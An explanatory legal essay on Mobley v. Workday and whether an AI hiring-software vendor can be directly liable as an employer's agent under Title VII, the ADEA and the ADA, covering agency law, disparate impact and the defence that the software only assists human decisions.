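# When an AI vendor becomes a legal agent of the organization that deploys it

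## Agency, delegation and disparate impact: the background

Many employers, landlords and lenders no longer read every application they receive. They use software, usually bought from an outside company, to score or rank applicants. Much of this software uses machine learning, so it derives its scoring rules from past data. The scores sometimes disadvantage a legally protected group, such as older or Black applicants. Legal responsibility may then fall on the organization that used the tool, the company that built it, or both. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), allowed a job applicant to proceed with a suit against the software company alone, on the theory that it was the legal agent of the employers that used its product. As of early December 2026, no court has decided on the merits that an AI hiring vendor is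 liable on this theory.

The theory joins two bodies of law. Agency law, which judges built up over centuries, concerns people and companies that act for others. Disparate-impact law dates from 1971 and concerns neutral-looking practices that exclude protected groups.

### The parties and the screening pipeline

Every case of this kind has three parties. The person screened wants a job, a home or a loan. The deployer is the organization that uses an AI tool to screen that person, and the vendor is the company that supplies the tool and builds or runs it. The person screened does not choose the vendor or the tool.

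Hiring software usually begins by parsing each résumé into fields such as past employers, dates, degrees and skills. It then computes a score, which may measure how well those fields match the job description or how closely the applicant resembles people the employer hired before. It sorts the applicants by score and applies a cut-off, which may be a fixed score or a fixed number of places. If the number of places is fixed, whether an applicant passes also depends on the other applicants' scores. The software sends rejections to applicants below the cut-off and passes the rest to a human recruiter.

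Some products stop at the score or the ranking and leave the rest of the sequence to the recruiter, but a ranking can work as a cut-off even where nobody has set one. If 600 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 40 files, the other 560 are in effect rejected because of their rank.

Derek Mobley's complaint describes one version of this pipeline. According to the district court's summary, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a company that sells human-resources software, and that none of the applications succeeded. He would follow a link from a site such as LinkedIn to the Workday platform on the employer's website, create an account and upload his résumé. For numerous positions he also had to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Workday advertised on its website "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward"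 ("dispositioning" means giving an application its final status). Mobley alleges that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

The deployer of a hiring tool writes the job description and decides which features to turn on, while the vendor designs the scoring model and often keeps its workings secret. In law, delegation means handing someone else a function that the deployer would traditionally perform itself, such as rejecting applicants. Storing résumés in a vendor's database is not delegation in this sense.

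### What makes someone an agent

The standard US statement of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Its § 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, that is, one that carries a duty of loyalty, between a principal and an agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on the Workday case, divides the definition into four elements:

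1. The principal shows that it agrees to have the other party act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent shows its own agreement, or otherwise consents.

Chang regards three of the four requirements for agency as easy for a hiring vendor to meet. The employer signs a services agreement and uploads its job postings, the screening serves the employer's hiring, and the vendor consents by doing the work. Under § 1.02 of the Restatement, whether the vendor is an agent depends on the facts of the relationship, even if the contract calls the vendor an "independent contractor."

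Control is the difficult element to establish, because an employer usually cannot inspect a vendor's scoring rules or direct how they apply in each case. Chang relies on the Restatement's official comments, under which a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgment, and a right of control survives even if the principal never uses it. On this view, the employer keeps enough control if it can reconfigure features, audit the outputs, override individual results or end the contract. The power to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since any customer can cancel a subscription. The power to override results and give new instructions during the relationship is better evidence, because the buyer of a finished product does not normally have it.

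Courts also differ in how much control they require. The Restatement reserves the stricter test, control over the "manner and means" of the work, for agents who are also employees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, includes those words in its general definition of an agent. Its model jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal*, last updated in July 2026, describes an agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control the manner and means of performing the services". Mobley's case is in a trial court within that circuit, so a jury that received the instruction unaltered would have to apply a stricter test than the one in § 1.01.

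The duty of loyalty is also hard to apply to an AI vendor. Workday has more than ten thousand business customers, according to Chang, and many of them presumably compete with one another for staff. The Restatement allows an agent to have several principals, so having many customers does not by itself rule out agency. But a company that sells everyone the same product looks less like a loyal representative than a lawyer or a broker does.

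These common-law details matter because Congress left "agent" undefined in the employment statutes, and the Supreme Court's general rule is that an undefined common-law term keeps its common-law meaning. Chang takes that rule from a 1992 decision on the word "employee" and therefore calls the Restatement the real foundation of the *Mobley* ruling. The district court never cited the Restatement, however. It asked whether employers had delegated a traditional function to Workday, and relied on the words of the statutes and on earlier appeals-court decisions. Tests of delegation and control will often lead to the same result, but a vendor that takes over a function completely and lets no customer interfere would pass the delegation test and might fail the control test.

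### Whose conduct, whose liability

Two questions about agency are easy to confuse: whether the deployer is legally responsible for what its vendor did, and whether the vendor is legally responsible for its own conduct.

A principal is vicariously liable when it has to pay for its agent's wrong. Under § 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, for example, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that its employees commit within the scope of their work. In 1998 the Supreme Court drew on such common-law agency principles to hold employers liable when supervisors harass subordinates. Section 7.07 fits software vendors poorly because it covers only agents whose manner and means of work the principal controls or has the right to control.

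A plaintiff who wants to sue the deployer seldom needs to rely on agency, because the deployer is answerable for its own conduct in choosing the tool and using it on its applicants. The deployer also cannot escape its duties by contract. The Supreme Court remarked in 1978 that an employer cannot avoid responsibility "by delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells", and the district court quoted that passage.

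*Mobley* concerns the vendor's own, or direct, liability. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against employment discrimination, applies to any "employer", which Congress defined as a business with at least fifteen employees "and any agent of such a person". The federal statutes on age and disability discrimination contain similar words. On the district court's reading, a vendor that is an employer's agent falls within this definition and must itself obey the ban on discrimination. Workday read the same words as only making employers liable for their agents.

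Under vicarious liability, the deployer is liable for the vendor's wrong even if the applicant doesn't sue the vendor. If the vendor is also directly liable, the applicant can sue it alone, as Mobley did.

An overview of agency doctrine on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) distinguishes the duties that principal and agent owe each other from the consequences of the agent's dealings with third parties. A rejected applicant is one such third party. How the vendor and deployer divide the cost of any liability is a separate question, governed mostly by their contract.

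### Legal agents and AI agents

Computer scientists use "agent" in another sense, to mean software that pursues a task through many steps without a human directing each one. Both senses involve acting for someone else, but *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against equating them. Legal agency requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. Agency law also relies on penalties to control agents, and penalties work only on someone who can suffer them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise notes that a human agent, unlike a program, agrees to be under the principal's control.

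Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent at common law. Kolt cites the comment in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) and describes this view as the apparent consensus. Some scholars disagree, and one argument in Kolt's survey is that if a principal uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

The *Mobley* theory does not depend on the outcome of that debate. The alleged agent is Workday, Inc., a corporation that can sign contracts and pay damages. The district court blurred this in places by referring to functions delegated to Workday's "tools" and to an "automated agent", but it concluded that the complaint adequately alleged that the company was the agent. The theory also does not require the tool to be an AI agent. A model that only produces a score for each applicant would raise the same issue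 if employers had delegated rejection decisions to it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Being an agent is not unlawful, so the applicant must also show discrimination. US law recognizes two kinds, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as a programmer writing a rule that takes ten points off every woman's score. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without justification, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. For example, a rule that takes ten points off for any long gap in employment mentions no group, but it may lower more women's scores than men's because more women have left work to raise children.

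Knowing about a disparate effect does not amount to intending it. The district court applied that rule when it dismissed Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims, finding it insufficient to argue that Workday was aware of its tools' effects. Disparate impact is the more important theory for software because few vendors set out to exclude anyone, and a scoring model can produce a disparity that nobody intended.

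Disparate-impact doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them.

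In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, made these cases harder to win. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and the employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuading the court stayed with the plaintiff. Congress reversed the second point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the present three steps into Title VII:

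1. The plaintiff proves that the defendant uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. In the example, the plaintiff shows that the penalty for employment gaps lowers women's chances of advancing.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It has to persuade the court that people with gaps really do perform worse in this job.
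3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the defendant refuses to adopt it. Ignoring gaps that ended many years ago might be one.

Under Title VII, a plaintiff must normally isolate the practice at fault, but may treat the whole decision process as a single practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A model that combines hundreds of inputs may fit that description. The second step refers to "the position in question", so a vendor that runs one model for nurses, cashiers and accountants may need a separate justification for each job. Title VII also forbids outright any attempt by a vendor or deployer to cure a disparity by setting a different cut-off for each race or sex on an employment test.

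The federal executive now wants to narrow all three steps. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, that its existing approach is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. The office said that plaintiffs must show strict causation from the complaint onwards, that job requirements are presumptively job related, and that an alternative must be equally effective. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, and Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. None of this amends the statute. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out that private plaintiffs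 can still sue, as Mobley is doing.

Mobley's disparate-impact claims have survived a motion to dismiss, the usual first test of a US lawsuit. When a court rules on such a motion, it assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. In July 2024 Mobley therefore needed only to allege facts from which the district court could plausibly infer that a disparity existed and that Workday's tools caused it. Workday did not yet have to justify the tools, nor did Mobley have to propose a better one.

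## How a hiring-software vendor can count as the employer's agent

### Mobley's applications and the course of the case

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Rita Lin, the federal trial judge hearing the case in northern California, recounts Derek Mobley's allegations and allowed his suit to go forward. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He studied finance at Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and later graduated with honors from ITT Technical Institute. His résumé shows that he left Morehouse in 1995, so a reader could infer his race and approximate age, and he alleges that hiring software can do the same. He began sending the applications at issue in 2017. He applied for a job at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract, and was rejected the next month. He alleges that the advertised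 qualifications mirrored those for the role he had.

On 21 February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. In January 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint because it contained too few facts to support any theory of Workday's liability, but let him amend it. On 12 July 2024 Lin allowed the amended disparate-impact claims to proceed, and in May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Three more named plaintiffs then joined, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin upheld the age claim again in March 2026, let claims under California law proceed in June, and refused Workday an immediate appeal in July. The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed that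 motion on 10 November 2026 and asked her to dissolve the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent of any employer.

### From "any agent" to delegated functions

In the July 2024 order, Lin began with the definition of "employer". Title VII includes "any agent" of an employer in that definition, and so do the federal statutes on age (the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, or ADEA) and disability (the Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA). None of the three explains what makes a company an agent, so Lin turned to four earlier decisions.

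The oldest case is the Supreme Court's *Manhart* (1978). Its footnote 33 contains the remark about corporate shells and adds that Title VII applies to "any agent" of a covered employer. The footnote alone is weak support, because the Court was discussing the employer's responsibility, not that of the company it delegates to.

In *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), the Eleventh Circuit wrote that a third party can itself be an "employer" if it has received "control of some of the employer's traditional rights", such as the right to hire or dismiss people.

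*Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982) most resembles a dispute about software. A benefits administrator calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The Second Circuit held that Title VII covered the administrator as an agent because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 1983, and the Second Circuit reinstated and modified it in 1984, both times on other grounds, according to the list of authorities in the EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), filed in support of Mobley. The First Circuit took a similar view of agency in *Carparts* (1994).

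Lin concluded from these cases that an outside company may be liable as an employer if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. The three appeals-court decisions come from outside the Ninth Circuit, so they did not bind her, and the Ninth Circuit can still reject the rule.

Mobley's complaint then had to allege such a delegation. Lin read it as alleging that Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She treated the rejections Mobley received in the middle of the night as a sign that the decisions were automatic. Screening is also close to the center of what Congress regulated, since Title VII forbids employers to "refuse to hire" on a protected ground and the ADA covers "job application procedures". A vendor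 whose product takes no part in the choice, such as a spreadsheet maker, would not be an agent under this reasoning.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software sent it, but the timing doesn't show whether the software applied a rule the employer wrote or a score the vendor's model produced. An employer can set automatic rules, for example to turn away anyone without a required license. Software that applied such a rule would be carrying out the employer's criteria by rote, and Workday would then look much like the spreadsheet maker. On a motion to dismiss, Mobley was entitled to the favorable inference, but to win at trial he will need evidence of what happened to his applications.

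Lin found it irrelevant that a program did the screening. She read the cases as depending on which function the employer handed over, not on how the other party performed it. In *Spirt*, the Second Circuit had not asked whether the administrator used an automated tool. If automation mattered, she reasoned, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a system designed to pay women less instead of doing the calculations itself.

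### Employment agency and indirect employer

Mobley had offered two other theories of why the statutes cover Workday. The first was that Workday is an "employment agency", a category that Congress regulated separately and defined as anyone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". The EEOC supported him in a brief, arguing that people have long associated screening and referring applicants with employment agencies, and that Workday allegedly does both to a significant degree.

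Lin disagreed. She held that to "procure" employees is to find them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn before he had any contact with Workday. The complaint alleged that Workday's systems "source candidates" but gave no facts to support this. She dismissed the theory without permission to amend. Bot Mutiny notes that Fetch, a feature now in dispute, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. That is closer to finding candidates than anything in the 2024 complaint, but Fetch became part of the case a year after Lin dismissed the theory.

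The other theory was that Workday is an "indirect employer". It comes from *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Under the Ninth Circuit's version, an organization can be liable if it interferes in a discriminatory way with someone's relationship to another employer and has "some peculiar control" over that relationship. The EEOC supported this theory too, because Workday allegedly controlled access to jobs with its customers. Lin did not rule on it, since the agent theory was enough to let the claims proceed.

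The indirect-employer theory could matter again if the agent theory fails. An agent must be subject to its principal's control, so a vendor that no customer can control is hard to call an agent. An indirect employer must control the applicant's access to the job, which a vendor can do even if it is independent of its customers. The plaintiffs later argued more directly that Workday is liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Lin struck that argument in June 2026 because, as Maatman and colleagues explain, the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

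### Workday's objections to the agent theory

Workday relies mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA as agents of their employer. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to protect businesses with limited resources, so it could hardly have intended to expose individual employees to liability. The court also considered personal liability unnecessary, because an employer that has paid damages for an employee's discrimination will quickly correct the employee. Workday inferred that the phrase "any agent" makes employers liable for their agents' acts but never makes the agents themselves liable.

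Lin replied that the Ninth Circuit had not considered outside companies, and that neither of the court's reasons applied to Workday. Workday is not an individual with limited resources. And because no one had alleged that Workday and its tools were under the "tight control" of its customers, suing Workday would not merely duplicate a suit against those customers.

Even so, *Miller* weakens one part of her reasoning. She described direct liability for agents as the plain meaning of the statutes, but the Ninth Circuit refused to apply those words to supervisors, even though a supervisor who hires and fires is an agent in any ordinary sense. If the plain meaning does not settle whether supervisors are liable, it cannot alone settle whether vendors are, so her conclusion has to rest largely on the statutes' purpose. Her distinction also fits a large company better than a small one. A start-up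 with six employees has limited resources and would be too small for Title VII to cover as an employer, yet its model might screen applicants for hundreds of large firms.

Lin's best argument about the statutes' purpose is a hypothetical that she put to Workday's lawyer at the hearing in May 2024. A vendor supplies a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers that use the tool do not know this. The lawyer acknowledged that there would be no viable claim of intentional discrimination against an employer that did not know what was happening. The vendor does know, but on Workday's reading, the statutes do not apply to the vendor because it is not an employer. Applicants would have suffered deliberate discrimination, and neither the vendor nor the employers would be liable for it. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory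 is intended to address".

The gap is narrower for the claims that remain in Mobley's own case. Disparate impact claims do not require intent, so an applicant can bring one even against an employer that did not know the tool's effects. Being able to sue the vendor as well still helps, because Mobley might otherwise have to sue more than 100 employers, each of which could answer that it does not know how the model works.

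Workday also argued that if every agent of an employer is liable, Congress had no reason to regulate employment agencies separately, and that courts should avoid readings that make part of a statute superfluous. Lin answered that the two categories cover different activities. An employment agency finds candidates and must not discriminate in referring them, whereas an agent performs the employer's own functions, such as rejecting applicants. A recruiter may only find and refer candidates, and on Mobley's allegations Workday performs employers' functions without finding candidates for them.

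Workday first raised the *Miller* and superfluity arguments at the hearing. In its written briefs, it had accepted that agents could be liable for delegated functions and disputed only whether Mobley had alleged enough facts. Lin therefore held that Workday had waived the two arguments, but she also rejected them on the merits. Workday also urged the court to wait for Congress to legislate. Lin saw no need to wait because she thought Congress had anticipated the problem when it included "agent" in the definition.

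The Ninth Circuit has not reviewed any of these answers. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to allow an immediate appeal on a different issue, whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA at all.

### Does the employer control the vendor?

Lin's remark about tight control helps Mobley avoid *Miller* but creates a difficulty under the common law, which requires an agent to be subject to the principal's control. This control requirement is the weakest part of the theory, and her order does not analyze it separately. One of the Workday features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). A recruiter can ignore a "low"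 rating but cannot inspect the rule that produced it if the model is proprietary.

Chang argues that the employer still has enough control because it can reconfigure features and override results. The argument depends on giving "agent" its common-law meaning, as the Supreme Court's *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) requires unless the statute dictates otherwise. Under the Restatement's comments, the principal's right of control includes giving "interim instructions" after the relationship has begun, and an employer that can reconfigure the software and override its results arguably has that right.

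Chang calls this arrangement "functional control inversion". Usually, the principal gives directions and the agent follows them. With an opaque screening model, the vendor makes the moment-to-moment decisions and the employer keeps background powers. Chang regards the employer as having delegated discretion, as a client does to a professional. Chang considers only the label new, because the principle was already present in Lin's refusal to distinguish between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a person.

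The comparison with professionals has limits. A client cannot dictate a lawyer's legal judgment, but can tell the lawyer what result to seek and ask for the reasons behind the advice. An employer may get no usable explanation of a score, and without one will struggle to give a meaningful instruction about the next score. Whether the background powers amount to control depends on what the contract and the product allow a particular employer to do.

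Chang also considers the objection that a vendor looks like an independent contractor if the customer can neither direct nor monitor its methods. Chang replies with the Restatement's rule that the facts of the relationship decide whether the vendor is an agent, whatever the parties call it. Under that rule, a contract clause calling Workday a contractor does not settle the question. But the rule does not answer the objection, which is that the customer lacks control in fact.

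Two Tenth Circuit decisions that Chang cites only in passing provide a better reply. In *Quigley v. Rosenthal* (2003), the court required control over the manner of work only if someone claims that the agent is an employee rather than an independent contractor. An independent contractor can therefore be an agent too, as an outside lawyer is. In *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020), the court wrote that a "minimal level of control" establishes agency. Mobley would probably meet that standard, but his case is in the Ninth Circuit, where the model jury instruction applies the "manner and means" test to agents in general.

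Lin avoided the difficulty by relying on delegated function. *Williams*, her most direct authority, uses "control" to mean the control over hiring that the employer gives to an outside body, while the Restatement uses it to mean the control that the principal keeps over the agent. Although Chang treats the two approaches as expressions of one principle, they can lead to different results. Where they do, *Darden*, which was decided after both *Spirt* and *Williams*, may help Workday. If the common-law meaning of "agent" governs, Workday can argue that delegated function alone is no longer enough and that the plaintiffs must also prove control.

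In its November 2026 filings, Workday disputed the other half of the theory, delegation. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that each customer turns on and configures the features it wants, and that the customer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. If this is accurate, employers keep a good deal of control, as the Restatement requires, but they have delegated less, and Lin's order requires delegation. If the plaintiffs stress how completely the software decides, they strengthen their case on delegation but weaken it on control. To satisfy both tests, they have to show that employers handed over the screening decision and kept a real power to change or reverse it.

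### A contrary decision on promotion exams

The First Circuit, which had decided *Carparts*, later refused to extend Title VII to an organization that supplied a test. Massachusetts's Human Resources Division, a state agency, wrote promotion exams for local police forces. Black and Hispanic officers who had sought promotion to sergeant sued both the state and the cities that employed them, alleging that the exams had a disparate impact. On the state's appeal, Chief Judge Lynch (2009) held for the court in *Lopez v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* that the state was not the officers' "employer" under Title VII. The claims against the cities continued.

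Workday can point to close parallels between the cities and its customers, as it describes them. The cities chose to use the state's exam and could have used another. They could weigh other factors alongside the score, and they made the final choice among candidates. The pass mark makes the comparison worse for Mobley, because the exam set a minimum score as well as informing the cities' judgment.

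Two features of the case limit its reach. Massachusetts claimed a state's constitutional immunity from suit, which no software company has. More important for the agent theory, the division got its role from state law rather than from the cities, whereas Workday screens applicants only because an employer has contracted for it. The legislature had also instructed the division to delegate administrative functions to the cities where practicable, which is the opposite of an employer delegating to a vendor. The decision therefore does not defeat Mobley's theory, but it shows that supplying an influential selection test is not always enough to make the supplier an employer under Title VII.

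### Loper Bright and the EEOC's change of course

In June 2024, two weeks before Lin's order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required federal judges to accept a regulator's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to find the statute's "single, best meaning" for themselves. The EEOC took its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools off its website in January 2025, and in April an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

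Workday challenged the age claim using *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron*. It argued that a 2017 decision in the same district, which allowed job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, was no longer valid because it rested on *Chevron* deference to the EEOC. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She held that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference and that the EEOC's longstanding view was persuasive in any case. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that judges no longer have to defer to regulators but may still agree with them.

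The argument is even weaker against the agent theory. Chang observes that neither Mobley's complaint nor Lin's orders relied on deference for the meaning of "agent". Lin worked from the statutory text and court decisions. She also permanently dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency three months after the EEOC urged her to accept it, which a judge deferring to the commission would not have done. Withdrawing the guidance therefore does not remove any basis for the July 2024 order.

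Chang goes further and argues that the EEOC's brief still counts in Mobley's favor. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may give a regulator's interpretation as much weight as its "power to persuade" warrants, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) also reads *Loper Bright* as appearing to endorse that decision. McGinnis and Pillari dispute this in *Against Deferential Skidmore* (2026), though they acknowledge that most scholars who have written on the subject disagree. They accept what they call "educational" *Skidmore*, under which a judge learns from the regulator's reasoning, but they consider it unlawful to give the regulator's view extra weight because of its expertise. If they are right, Lin's March 2026 ruling on the age claim, which relied partly on *Skidmore*, loses some of its support, but her ruling on agents does not.

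The brief may carry little extra weight even under *Skidmore*, because judges also consider whether a regulator has been consistent, and the commission has since withdrawn the 2023 guidance that the brief cited. The EEOC also cited a 1987 policy statement and its 2009 compliance manual for the agent theory, so the position was not new, although Mondaq's *EEOC Argues Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Tools Are Subject to Title VII* called the commission's theories novel.

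*Loper Bright* poses a different risk to Mobley, because judges who interpret Title VII for themselves may read it more narrowly than the EEOC did. Foley & Lardner's *Loper Bright's Evolving Application In Labor Case Appeals* describes a Sixth Circuit case in which a client of a company named Zep had harassed a Zep employee. An EEOC regulation made an employer liable for such harassment if it had been negligent. The Sixth Circuit declined to follow the regulation and held that Zep was liable only if it had intended the harassment to occur. An appeals court that interpreted "any agent" just as independently could decide that the common-law meaning includes control, and would then have to determine how much control Workday's customers have.

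## The defence that the software only assists

How much control Workday's customers have is partly a question of fact. Workday says that its customers make every hiring decision and the software only helps them. That account can support the assistive defence, which holds that a vendor has not taken over the employer's function of rejecting applicants if its tool only informs a human decision. In a March 2025 brief, Workday argued that the software applies criteria the employer chose, that a human at the employer makes the final decision, and that each customer switches on and configures the features it wants. One of these arguments can hold where another fails. For example, an employer may switch on a feature without choosing its criteria, and a recruiter may have the final say without anyone opening the applicants' files.

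### The employer's own criteria

In July 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in principle that a vendor is not an agent if its product only carries out the employer's criteria. She gave the example of an employer that sorts people by birthdate in a spreadsheet program and filters out everyone over forty. The employer, which chose to exclude people by age and set the cut-off, has discriminated, but the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent because the program takes no part in determining whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. A vendor therefore does not become an agent just because its product automates a task or is used in an unlawful rejection.

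Workday places its own product in this category, arguing that customers buy it "off the shelf," as they buy Microsoft Word. A customer can set the software to reject every applicant who is unwilling to relocate, and to send the rejection email immediately or after a delay. Workday says this feature involves no AI.

A rule of this kind could explain the rejection that Mobley received at 1:50 a.m. *Mobley v. Workday* (See and Tyman, 2024) had already suggested that such a fast rejection might only reflect an employer's "knockout" criteria, minimum requirements that end an application if the applicant fails one. The first four people to join the suit all said that some of their rejection emails cited unmet minimum requirements, although they believed they had met them. Those emails are consistent with a knockout rule, but also with an employer sending the same text to every unsuccessful applicant.

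Lin returned to the spreadsheet example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She wrote that Workday has not denied anyone a recommendation if the screening was "based only on criteria that were specifically selected by the employer alone", even if the employer ran the screening on Workday's platform.

Many scores are not based on the employer's criteria alone. In Candidate Skills Match, the Workday feature that compares a résumé with a job posting, the employer writes the posting, but the vendor's model extracts the skills from it and determines how closely the applicant's skills match them. An employer could also write a knockout rule that depends on a vendor's score, for example by rejecting everyone whose match is "low". The settings would show a rule that the employer wrote, but the rejection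 would also depend on the vendor's model, and the employer might have no idea why a given applicant failed.

Software that learns from an employer's past choices is harder to classify. Mobley alleges that another feature, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. Workday told Lin at a hearing that the connector only gives customers access to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence. If Workday is right, the relevant company is the one that supplied the connected test. But if the connector works as Mobley alleges, its criteria were copied from the employer's behavior, though nobody at the employer selected them and perhaps nobody knew of them. Lin left open whether Workday's recommendations are "mere rote implementation of employer preferences" and will consider the question on fuller evidence.

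### The human who makes the final decision

Workday told the court that every application remains available for individual review and that customers can ignore whatever an AI feature reports. Some customers read applications one at a time, while others sort applicants into groups and reject them in bulk, or review only applicants recommended by someone they know. Workday says it encourages no particular method, apart from emphasizing the importance of human decision-making.

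Mobley proposed a collective of people over forty who "were denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that the collective had no members, because the company does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success". Lin compared this denial with Workday's other statements. Its website advertised "job recommendations" driven by AI and machine learning. In a written answer to the plaintiffs' questions, Workday had also said that Candidate Skills Match uses AI to "determine the extent to which the applicant's skills match the role". Lin found that Workday had not explained why this did not count as recommending or assessing applicants.

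The marketing is weaker evidence than Workday's written answer. "Job recommendations" may mean suggesting jobs to people, not people to employers, and the website's other phrase, "automatically dispositioning" candidates, would also describe the relocation rule. The written answer describes how a particular feature works, and a rating of how well someone fits a role is an assessment in the ordinary sense. However, the answer does not show how often recruiters act on the rating.

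Lin then considered what would follow if Workday's AI could not reject anyone without the employer's participation. She held that the collective would still have members. Mobley's theory is that the software participates in the decision, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections", so a person with a "low" match rating could count as having been denied a recommendation. Her definition of such a denial has three parts:

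1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

This was a preliminary ruling on who should receive notice of the suit. The standard was close to the lenient one for a motion to dismiss, and Lin declined to weigh Workday's evidence against Mobley's allegations. Her definition requires only that the result reached the employer, so an applicant whose "low" rating no recruiter noticed would fit it, even though the rating had no effect on the rejection. She also did not decide which ratings count as a recommendation. She asked whether anything less than "strong" would be a denial and told the parties to try to agree on a definition.

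### Features that each customer switches on

The lawsuit now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match is part of Workday Recruiting, the company's hiring product, and reports "pending" or "unable to score" when it has no rating. The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, which Workday acquired in April 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a requisition, the employer's formal request to fill a vacancy. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, Fetch finds current employees and previously unsuccessful applicants who might suit other openings.

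These features can disadvantage people in different ways. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight rate applications that a recruiter is supposed to consider. People whom Fetch passes over have not applied for the new opening, so they receive no rejection and may never learn that the job existed. The argument that a human makes the final decision fits Fetch poorly, because a recruiter who sees only the names it brings up makes no decision about anyone else.

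In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI features and added the people those features had scored to the collective, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Judge orders Workday to provide a list of customers* (2025). Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform. According to Chang, Lin let Workday leave out a customer only if Workday could show that the AI features had given that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer had never used them to screen anyone. The customer's choice of settings therefore matters most when it leaves a feature off, because it has then delegated nothing to that feature. Switching a feature on does not make the vendor's scoring method the customer's own.

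The July 2025 order concerned membership of the collective, and Lin postponed the question of whether the HiredScore features score people in a materially different way. Chang reads the order more broadly, as extending a vendor's liability to a whole family of products. The law firm Seyfarth objects that the court has mostly referred to Workday's "AI recommendation system" without defining the term. The objection has some force, because an employer that uses only Fetch has delegated a different task from one that relies on Spotlight to decide which applications to read.

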